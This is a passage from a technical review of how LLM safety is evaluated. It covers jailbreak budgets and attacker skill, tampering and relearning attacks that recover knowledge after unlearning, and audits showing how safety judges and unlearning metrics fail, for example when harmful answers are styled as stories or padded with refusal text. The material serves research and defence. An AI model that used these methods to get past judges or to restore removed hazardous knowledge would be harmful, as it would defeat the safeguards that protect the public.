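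Skill still matters when budgets are equal. With 100 calls, the average success rates of the attacks that search or resample ranged from 28% to 99%, so a defence tested only against the weakest of them would look stronger than it is. Nguyen and colleagues also ask researchers to report the stopping rule and the number of separate searches, because someone who restarts a failed search has a larger budget than the stated limit suggests.

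One way to choose which attacks to test is to require a minimum set of attack classes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a standard built from 67 kinds of technique, most of them from public sources, and their combinations. A model that fails lacks protections that other companies already use, but one that passes isn't necessarily secure. The standard leaves out attacks that search for weaknesses in a particular live model, because these cost too much to run at scale, so models that pass still need adaptive testing.

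The same report measured how much skill matters by comparing 1,000 random combinations of techniques with 500 chosen by one experienced tester. The researchers counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas.

| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Expert (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
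| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's success rate was far higher, but the order of the models stayed the same. Across the five areas on Grok and Gemini, random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both approaches found much the same weak spots. This suggests that a low-effort standard procedure can rank systems reasonably well even when it badly understates the danger. But the expert had to use the same list of techniques, and someone free to invent new ones might have produced a different order.

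*Claudini* (2026) argues that every defence should at least be tested against AI agents that develop new attacks within a fixed compute budget. The test is repeatable only while the agent stays the same, so comparing defences over time would require retesting the older ones against each new agent.

Bayoumi and colleagues' eight adaptive runs took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, so computing time is not a good reason to skip adaptive testing altogether. To rank defences fairly, testers can use a similar procedure, with the same attackers, budget, feedback and stopping rule for every defence and for the undefended model. Skilled testers can then attack the leading defences without those limits. A successful attack shows that a defence can be broken, whatever its rank, while the strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on how much effort the testers made.

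Measuring effort also shows that a defence can be useful without being almost perfect. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average number of attempts per request by the ASR to get the number of attempts per success, then compares this number with and without the defence. Suppose an attacker averages 2 attempts per request and succeeds on 80% of requests without a defence, but averages 8 attempts and succeeds on 20% with it. The defence raises the number of attempts per success from 2.5 to 40, so the attacker needs 16 times as many attempts, even though the defence can still be broken.

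## Trying to recover knowledge that was supposedly removed

Most of the attackers in the previous section could only send text to a model. Someone who has the weights can also change the model, and so can test unlearning more directly. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of biology questions correctly. After unlearning, it scores 25%, which is what guessing would give. Brief training on text that contains none of the answers then raises its score to 65%. The model can't have learned the answers from that text, so they were probably still in the weights, and unlearning had only made them harder to reach.

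Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the final weights would have been no different, apart from randomness in training, had the other year been correct. In symbols,

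I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers try to get the answers out instead. If they succeed, the information was there. If they fail, it may be gone, or the attempt may have been too weak.

Recovery tests fall into four classes:

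- Relearning may use part of the forget set, related text or something unrelated.
- Activation attacks work much as steering does, but aim to bring the knowledge back.
- Compression stores the weights with less numerical precision, or deletes those that seem unimportant.
- Optimised prompts add text found by a search algorithm, as GCG does.

Compression is the easiest recovery method to interpret. It rounds the model's weights, which may undo any change from unlearning that was smaller than the rounding step, and it adds no knowledge of biology. Training and optimised prompts can both add information, so a higher score could mean either that the model still had the knowledge or that the recovery method supplied it.

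### Eight methods under eleven attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn WMDP's biology material from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model during each run and added one public model, for a total of 65. They tested every model with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, which change the model's activations or weights.

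Their unlearning score combines forgetting with general ability:

score = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25).

W and W′ are accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after unlearning, and U and U′ are general ability before and after. The measure of general ability gives half its weight to a test of written answers and a quarter to each of two multiple-choice tests. A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on the biology questions and has lost no general ability. For the method RR, W fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and U from about 0.65 to 0.64, so the score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96.

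The table shows the best-scoring version for each method. The last three columns give accuracy on the biology questions.

| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
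| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU + LAT | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompts recovered very little knowledge from RR, but tampering recovered almost all of it. Fine-tuning was especially effective, never taking more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR, which trains a model to resist further training, held up, but its model could barely write fluently.

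The unlearning score uses only accuracy measured without an attack, so it is a poor guide to how well the forgetting lasts. Among the methods that left a usable model, RMU came fourth on the score but did best under tampering. RMU + LAT, a version trained to withstand changes to its activations, did worse than plain RMU under both kinds of attack.

### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for unknown prompts

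Nobody can try every prompt, so a model that resists all known prompt attacks may still fail against a new one. Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning as a harsher test, much as engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they expect in use. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a private prompt attack, which most of the team could not access, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

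A company that never releases its weights can therefore still learn from fine-tuning its own model, because if fine-tuning doesn't bring the knowledge back, a new prompt probably won't either. The evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests, since all 65 are snapshots of eight methods applied to one base model. Some of the fine-tuning also used biology papers from the forget set, which may have taught the model some of the answers. If so, fine-tuning would beat prompts even on a model that had truly forgotten. The estimate would still be cautious, but it wouldn't show that any knowledge had survived unlearning.

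### Relearning from text without the answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to choose training text that wouldn't itself teach the model the answers. In benign relearning, the text is harmless, relates to the forgotten material and doesn't answer the test questions. For WMDP, they trained unlearned models on paragraphs of general knowledge and had a judge model rate written answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The original Zephyr 7B scored 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.27, and relearning raised it to 6.2. With NPO, the score fell to 1.29 and rose to 4.97 after relearning.

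Some of this rise may come from regained fluency and general biology rather than the hazardous facts, because a model that produces gibberish gets the lowest rating. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers made Llama 2 7B memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, removed it with gradient ascent, and then trained the model on general facts about three characters. They measured how closely the model's continuations of 15 passages matched the book, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after it and 0.78 after relearning. General facts about the characters can't teach a model the book's exact wording, which suggests that the model still held the excerpt after unlearning.

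A small experiment by Hu and colleagues with lists of first names suggests how this happens. In the training lists, "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. The researchers then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model produced the pair again in every test if it had appeared seven times in each original list, but never if it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made both names less likely without removing the association between them.

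### Shared sentence structure

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the relearning tests of the BLUR benchmark, which had appeared to show that text on the same topic is best at bringing removed knowledge back. BLUR trained on each text for one full pass, and the texts differed in length, so some models got more training steps than others. With equal steps, and the best result reported for each text, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as passages about Harry.

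Yoon and colleagues then used TOFU to compare the effects of topic and sentence structure in the relearning data. The model had to forget ten invented authors and was tested on their full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, relearning on the first set restored none of the names, although they appeared in its text. Relearning on the second set restored names after only a few steps.

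Training on other authors' names seems to have brought back the forgotten names by restoring the opening words of the answers. Answers in the forget set began with nearly the same words, roughly "The full name of the author is", and unlearning made this opening much less likely but suppressed the names less. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names stayed suppressed in the same test. The average score on retained authors was also higher, at 0.31 instead of 0.16. However, a relearning set written to match the new wordings would be a harder test.

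One relearning set isn't enough to compare methods. A method may look robust only because the relearning text had the wrong sentence structure, so each method needs to be tested with text in several formats, using the same number of training steps each time.

### Recovery through prompts

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026), Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya leave the weights unchanged and look for the most effective of several prompt attacks. They also wrote 100 safe questions on subjects close to WMDP's biology questions, to check for damage that a broad knowledge test would miss. The table shows accuracy for some of their models.

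| Model and method | WMDP, asked directly | WMDP, best prompt attack | Nearby safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69% | – | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 29% |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 66% | – | 98% |
| RMU | 32% | 36% | 47% |
| NPO | 25% | 52% | 26% |

On Llama, RMU and SimNPO look equally good before an attack, but RMU resists attacks better. That resistance is partly a sign of damage, because the model also scored at about chance on the safe questions. RMU's result on Zephyr is better evidence, since that model kept almost all of its general knowledge. There, RMU did much better than NPO under attack, although it did worse on direct questions.

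SimNPO's 60% came from an attack that needs the model's gradients, while two black-box attacks left the model at chance. On Llama, the two methods might therefore differ little for a company that keeps its weights private, but would differ greatly for one that publishes them. Resistance to prompts is also a poor guide to resistance to training. Łucki and colleagues had earlier found that training a model unlearned with RMU on just five samples from the retain set raised its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%.

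Diamant and colleagues had to drop PAIR because the attacking model kept including clues about the answers in its prompts. The clues were easy to spot because the prompts were in ordinary English, but nobody can read what an optimised string of odd-looking text contains.

### The objection that the test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many recovery tests can't tell retained knowledge from knowledge added by the test. Their simplest argument is a count of bits. Łucki and colleagues had used a 100-token optimised prompt to reach about 55% on roughly 1,300 WMDP questions. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the correct answers amount to

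1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits. The whole prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, which is in principle enough to hold all the answers.

The prompt would actually need to hold even less information, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. By a standard result in information theory, raising accuracy from 25% to 55% on 1,300 questions takes only about 380 bits. Although the prompt had room for that much, it's unclear how the answers could have got into it, because the search used fewer than ten questions and had no direct access to the other answers.

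Feng and colleagues tested whether a prompt can add knowledge to a model. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B until it had memorised the WMDP biology test, then used this copy and seven of the questions to optimise a prompt. When they placed the prompt before the same questions, the score of the ordinary model, which had never seen the answers, rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The gain can't be recovered knowledge, because this model hadn't unlearned anything. But the prompt could have added something other than biology knowledge, such as a better way of handling multiple-choice questions. Comparing it with a prompt optimised on a copy that hadn't memorised the test would help to distinguish these explanations.

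Fine-tuning has the same problem. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it can't have known TOFU's invented authors. Feng and colleagues trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of them, and its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly. The authors' lives are unrelated, so the model must have picked up regularities in how the questions were written. In a normal recovery test, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

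WMDP has such regularities too. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model could therefore go from 25% to 46% by learning to choose the longest option, without recovering any biology. For most of the methods in Che and colleagues' table, the model scored well above 46% after tampering, so this trick alone doesn't explain their results, though several tricks together might explain more.

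The measured recovery also depends on the answer format. One optimised prompt raised an unlearned model's score to 53.9% when Feng and colleagues graded the multiple-choice letter it chose, but only to 26.3% when it had to write the answer. They recommend reporting results in several formats and stating an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

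Deeb and Roger's test answers much of this objection, although it was published earlier. They choose facts that don't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. If the facts really are independent, the retraining can't teach the model the ones in the test. But because unlearning suppressed both groups, undoing the suppression for one may undo it for the other.

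They report a recovery rate,

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

Both models get the same retraining, so a general improvement in answering multiple-choice questions should affect both. Deeb and Roger tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Accuracy on the dates of events came back even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%.

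Correct guesses count towards the recovery rate, so even a model that knows nothing scores above zero. If the original model's accuracy is 80%, a model that gets 25% by guessing has a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to 70.4% accuracy, which is about 83% of the original model's lead over guessing. That is somewhat lower than 88% but supports the same conclusion.

Results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but stayed below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to remove. This was only one dataset, but TOFU also adds its invented authors by fine-tuning, so the benchmark may make some methods look better than they would on ordinary knowledge.

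*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a similar test on Llama 3.2 3B. In the most extreme case, training on 10% to 30% of the forget set raised accuracy on separate forgotten items from zero to over 60%.

This design needs facts that are independent, so it can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. It can also miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest.

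### Running the same test on a model that never knew

The most direct way to answer the objection is to give the same relearning to a model that never had the knowledge. Any rise in that model's score must come from the relearning itself. Deeb and Roger ran this control with a model that had never seen the birthdays. Its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, so the relearning taught it very little about the birthdays in the test.

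*Forgetting by Rewriting* (November 2026), a study of small image classifiers, shows how misleading a test without this control can be. The models had to forget one of ten handwritten digits. After researchers refitted the last layer on all ten, two unlearned models recognised the forgotten digit 97% to 98% of the time, but models retrained without that digit reached about 95% after the same refitting. Nearly all of the apparent recovery was therefore new learning, though without the retrained models for comparison it would have looked as if unlearning had failed completely.

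Retraining a language model as a control usually costs too much. O'Brien and colleagues built the nearest equivalent by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on all the data and others on data filtered to remove documents that might concern biological threats, around 8% to 9% of the total in the strictest version. They also applied circuit breaking, the method listed as RR in Che and colleagues' table, to the unfiltered model.

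Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology soon led the model with circuit breaking to answer the hazardous questions again, but didn't change the filtered models' scores. Both kinds of model were trained on the same articles, so the articles can't have taught the answers. Circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, and almost any further training could expose it.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models directly on WMDP's forget set. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the other safeguards. Che and colleagues had needed at most 16 steps to recover the knowledge. The two studies used different base models, but the gap is so large that those 16 steps are unlikely to have taught the models the knowledge from scratch.

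The control also supported part of Feng and colleagues' case. Activation attacks were surprisingly effective on the filtered models with multiple-choice questions, but not when the researchers scored each answer without showing the other options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks exploited general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Without a model known to lack the knowledge, the multiple-choice results would have looked like evidence that the attacks had recovered it.

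A filtered model is an imperfect control, though. The filter was deliberately broad and may have removed background biology along with the hazardous material, which would make the model slower to learn than one that lacked only the hazardous facts. The filter may also have missed some hazardous documents. And filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in the prompt.

### Which conclusions survive

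The evidence still supports the claim that common unlearning methods leave much of a model's original knowledge in its weights, despite the objection that further training could have taught the model the answers. The best evidence comes from tests where the training material could hardly have supplied them: independent facts, the wording of a novel, and Wikipedia articles that had no effect on a filtered model. These tests cover only some methods on fairly small models, so they don't prove that unlearning must fail.

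The exact amount of recovered knowledge is much less certain. A score after relearning mixes old knowledge with new learning and guesses, and a control makes it possible to subtract the last two:

share recovered = (unlearned − control) / (original − control),

with all three models measured after the same relearning. Suppose the original model scores 70%, the unlearned one 60% and the control 45%. Dividing 60 by 70 suggests that 86% of the knowledge came back, but the corrected figure is (60 − 45)/(70 − 45) = 60%. Few studies of language models have a suitable control, so most published recovery figures are better for showing that knowledge remained than for measuring how much.

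Rankings based on optimised prompts and multiple-choice questions are the least reliable, because a prompt may help the model pick the right letter without recovering the removed knowledge. Diamant and colleagues' finding that SimNPO is weaker than RMU on Llama would be more convincing if it also held for written answers.

For a developer who publishes a model's weights, the difference between hidden and removed knowledge matters mainly because it affects how hard the knowledge is for an attacker to recover. With enough time and the right documents, an attacker could teach the subject even to a filtered model, but those documents may be hard to get. According to O'Brien and colleagues, building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A method therefore offers some protection if it forces an attacker to collect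 such material, but very little if training on Wikipedia is enough to defeat it.

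## Checking the judges and metrics themselves

Researchers can check a metric or a judge by testing it on models or responses whose true state they already know, much as doctors check a new blood test on people known to have a disease and people known to be healthy. Several teams have done this, and their results cast doubt on some published rankings.

### Unlearning metrics tested on models with a known history

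Dorna and colleagues built such a check for 12 unlearning metrics. They trained 60 copies of Llama 3.2 1B on material from TOFU. They trained 30 on all the facts, including those about the 20 invented authors in the forget set, and the other 30 without the facts about those authors. They also varied the format so that a metric couldn't do well just by detecting familiar wording. Some copies in the first group learned the facts from reworded answers or biographies. Some in the second group were trained on wrong answers to the same questions, or on biographies of celebrities.

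A faithful metric gives higher scores to models that contain the facts than to models that lack them. Dorna and colleagues measure this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For each score cut-off, the curve plots the share of models containing the facts that score above it against the share of models lacking them that do. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than a randomly chosen model from the second. A metric no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

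ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording a model reproduces, has an AUC of 0.79, meaning it ranks about 711 of 900 pairs correctly. A model with no information about an author can still score well by matching the parts of the answer that don't contain the fact.

The audit also tests whether a verdict of successful unlearning holds up when the model changes. The first test stores the weights at 4-bit precision. This adds no knowledge, so the score shouldn't rise:

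robustness to reduced precision = score before / score after, capped at 1.

If the score doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, the robustness is 0.5. In the second test, an unlearned model and a retrained model both train on the forget set for one pass. Both will learn something, but the unlearned model shouldn't learn faster:

robustness to relearning = retrained model's rise / unlearned model's rise, capped at 1.

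ROUGE scored 0.93 on the first test and 0.48 on the second. The table shows some of the other metrics, with an overall score based on harmonic means.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Reduced precision | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
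| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K%++ (a privacy attack) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength did best overall, followed by exact memorisation, which is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the earlier ones. Truth ratio was the most faithful metric but did poorly under relearning.

The robustness scores are harder to interpret than the faithfulness scores. When a score jumps after relearning, the metric may have missed knowledge that a better metric would have found, or the unlearning method may have hidden the knowledge from any test of the model's outputs. The audit also tested each metric only on models that the metric had rated as successfully unlearned, so different metrics were tested on different models. All of these results come from one small model and one benchmark.

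The audit also bears on OpenUnlearning's ranking of methods, in which privacy scores put SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL well ahead of the other five. The four privacy attacks behind those scores had low robustness scores, 0.48 to 0.61 for reduced precision and 0.40 to 0.59 for relearning. The privacy score uses these attacks to compare a model with a retrained one. The audit didn't test that comparison directly, but the gap between the top three and the rest now looks less certain.

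### The same audit with images

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the audit with 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that takes both images and text, and found a different ranking. BLEU, another measure of overlapping wording, came first with an overall score of 0.950, and ROUGE came second with 0.921. ROUGE scored 0.964 for robustness to relearning, twice its score in the text-only audit.

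The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which TOFU uses for forget quality, was the most faithful metric, with an AUC of 0.991. Its high score is not very surprising, because the test compares each model with one that never learned the facts. Accuracy on classification and fill-in-the-blank questions had AUCs of only 0.604 and 0.626, so these two metrics barely separated the two groups.

Both audits rank Min-K%++ worst. They don't contradict each other about the best metric, because Chen and colleagues didn't include extraction strength or exact memorisation. But ROUGE's large improvement suggests that a metric's reliability depends on the benchmark and the model, so the best metric in an audit on TOFU may not be the best elsewhere.

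### Low scores with the answer still there

Neither audit's faithfulness test included unlearned models. A metric can separate models that learned the facts from models that never did, and still fail on a model that learned them and then went through unlearning.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, give an example from TOFU in which the model is asked what language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes her books in. The original model answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, it answered "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original wording had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06. ROUGE had dropped from 1.00 to 0.20 because the new answer shares only three words with the old one, but one of those words is "English", which answers the question.

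A second example has even better scores. A model unlearned with gradient ascent repeated the word "always" when asked about the jobs of another author's parents. Probability, ROUGE and truth ratio were all 0.00, which counts as perfect forgetting on all three metrics, although a reader would call the model broken.

English is an easy guess, so the first example proves little by itself. Li and colleagues therefore collected many alternative answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had a judge model rate how close each was in meaning to the original answer. The answers after NPO were almost as close as the original model's most likely alternatives, and much closer than a retrained model's answers. Guessing can't explain that difference, because the retrained model could guess too.

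Their explanation is that probabilities must add up to one, so when training makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely. The probability tends to move to answers the model already favoured, many of which are rewordings of the original. NPO directly lowers the probability of the original wording, so that probability is a particularly poor test of NPO. Extraction strength also depends on the exact wording and could miss the same leak. Detecting it requires checking what the answers mean, usually with a judge, which also needs auditing.

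### One set of attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight jailbreak attacks, using 50 harmful requests and three small open models. The first judge, keyword matching, counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second is a fine-tuned classifier that gives each response a risk score. The third is a general model, Qwen3-30B, which follows a written rubric. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) across the three models for four of the attacks.

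| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception (fictional scenes) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |

The translation attack puts the request into a language that is rare in the training data, such as Zulu, and translates the response back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks when scored by keywords or by the classifier, and last when scored by the rubric. The researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

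No simple correction could make these judges agree, because the classifier gives the translation attack a much higher ASR than the rubric judge does, but gives DeepInception a much lower one. Comparisons between models were more consistent, as Vicuna had the highest average ASR with all three judges.

### How the rubric works

The rubric comes from Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who wanted a score for how much useful help a response gives. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

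(1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks how to cheat in an online exam. The model warns against it and then gives advice that sounds believable but is vague. The warning doesn't make it a refusal, so r = 0. If the judge gives it 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, the score is (2 + 4 − 2)/8 = 0.5. Under the rule that Nguyen and colleagues used, only a score above 0.5 counts as a success, so this attack fails. With a 3 for specificity the score would be 0.625 and the attack would succeed. The instructions tell the judge to choose the higher rating when unsure, so borderline answers will tend to count as successes.

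Under the rubric, a response is a refusal if it contains nothing relevant to the request, even if it begins politely. This is why the translation attack scores so low.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly and colleagues found that their judge agreed well with people, while earlier methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. They say this is partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so its answers sound compliant but are often poor.

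That agreement was measured for the original judge, though, and may not hold for another model given the same instructions. Nguyen and colleagues say they didn't validate Qwen3-30B as a judge, and they also used it to write the persuasive prompts and guide PAIR. It gave the highest possible score to every one of Vicuna's answers to the 50 persuasive prompts. The answers may deserve that score, but the result would be easier to believe if it came from an independent judge.

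The 2.7% is more trustworthy than most of the rubric scores, because the researchers' own reading supports it.

### A ranking that changed with the search

The same study shows that changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking, even with the same judge. On Vicuna, DeepInception had one response per request and scored 32% by the rubric. The rewriting attack, which rephrases a request over several rounds, had five searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to one such search, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

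Both gaps are large for a test with 50 requests, though each comes from a single run. The change also reduced the number of responses and the number of starting points for rewriting, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Anyone auditing a judge has to hold the number of attempts and the search structure constant, or the audit will mix their effects with the judge's.

### Accuracy close to a coin toss

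The largest human audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026). It has 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models, which the researchers attacked in five ways using 100 requests from HarmBench. People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed on whether the response was harmful in 95% of them.

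They then tested four safety judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. Average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and it varied with the model under attack. On responses to unmodified requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 3 27B.

To save money, the researchers labelled only responses that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the flag for 1,437 responses and disagreed for 5,205, so the flag was right only 22% of the time. This figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the sample, because they left out every response that the judge had rated as safe, and most of those were easy cases, such as outright refusals.

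A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on which responses are used to measure it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain refusals. One judge flags the other 100, and 22 of those are really harmful. A second judge gets every plain refusal right but guesses at random on the 100 flagged responses. Its accuracy is 95% over the whole set and 50% on the flagged responses, and a developer could truthfully report either figure. It would flag about 50 responses, giving an ASR of 5% when the true rate is 2.2%. When real successes are rare, a judge with high overall accuracy can therefore still give a very inaccurate ASR.

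Other audits, with different samples, give better results. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two people label 240 responses, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. On the 132 clear-cut responses, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (about 78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (about 77%). The other 108 were ambiguous or partial answers, which may have no correct yes-or-no verdict.

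*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used 596 labelled responses from HarmBench's validation set. A specialised classifier found 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models were rarely wrong when they flagged a response, but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. If the true ASR were 40%, the classifier would report about 47% and the weakest chat model about 3%.

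### What the remedies can do

*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests several ways to get more reliable results, including multiplying the ASR by the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In the paper's example, an attack that draws many responses went from the highest ASR to the lowest after this correction. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back harmful responses that the judge missed. The judge-error formula from measurement theory accounts for both.

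Another remedy is to collect several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right and errors are independent, five flags give 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71%, confidence that the attack worked at least once, and it takes about 12 to reach 95%. But a judge that wrongly flags one response to a request will often wrongly flag the next for the same reason, so the real confidence is probably lower.

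The researchers also released two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which judges did best, but this raises their average accuracy to only about 70%. Dropping the hard cases also changes what the ASR measures. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, a benchmark without it can't show how well a defence handles it. JudgeStressTest collects 971 responses that most judges got wrong, which makes it useful for testing new judges.

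Taking a vote among judges didn't help much. On some requests the four judges agreed almost completely and were still wrong.

### When style changes the verdict

A response's style can also affect a judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. New human labels matched the old ones 99% to 100% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which responses were harmful.

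The HarmBench judge was much less consistent. Its false-negative rate, the share of harmful responses it classified as safe, rose from 0.12 to 0.36 when the responses were stories. With 50 harmful responses, it missed 18 instead of 6. It also raised fewer false alarms, so the number of responses it flagged fell from 55 to 39. The measured ASR would have dropped by 16 points with no real change in harm.

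Other judges reacted differently. ShieldGemma's false-negative rate rose from 0.50 to 0.70, while Llama Guard missed slightly fewer harmful stories but raised more false alarms. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. A defence that happens to change how a model writes, or an attack based on fiction, could therefore look better or worse depending on the judge.

Adding text around a harmful answer can cause more judging errors. Eiras and colleagues found that WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, missed every harmful response once they added harmless text before and after it. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, adding a single refusal sentence at the start changed between 39% and 88% of the chat models' verdicts. This is a realistic problem when comparing defences, because some train a model to open with a refusal and the model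 may then answer anyway.

Tone can shift graded ratings of quality, which steering benchmarks also use. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone, while trying to keep the information the same, lowered the average rating by 0.44 points with one model and by 1.95 with another.

### A judge that resembles the filter

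Eiras and colleagues point out that companies use safety judges both to score benchmarks and to filter live conversations. The same model, or a closely related one, can therefore be both the defence and the judge that scores it.

Suppose a defence's output filter blocks 80 of 100 harmful answers and lets 20 through. A judge that detects 80% of harmful answers, and whose errors are independent of the filter's, would flag 16 of those 20. If the judge is the same model as the filter, with the same threshold, it would flag none, because it has already classified all 20 as safe. The reported ASR would then be 0%, while a rival defence that also let 20 harmful answers through, but used a filter unrelated to the judge, would get 16%.

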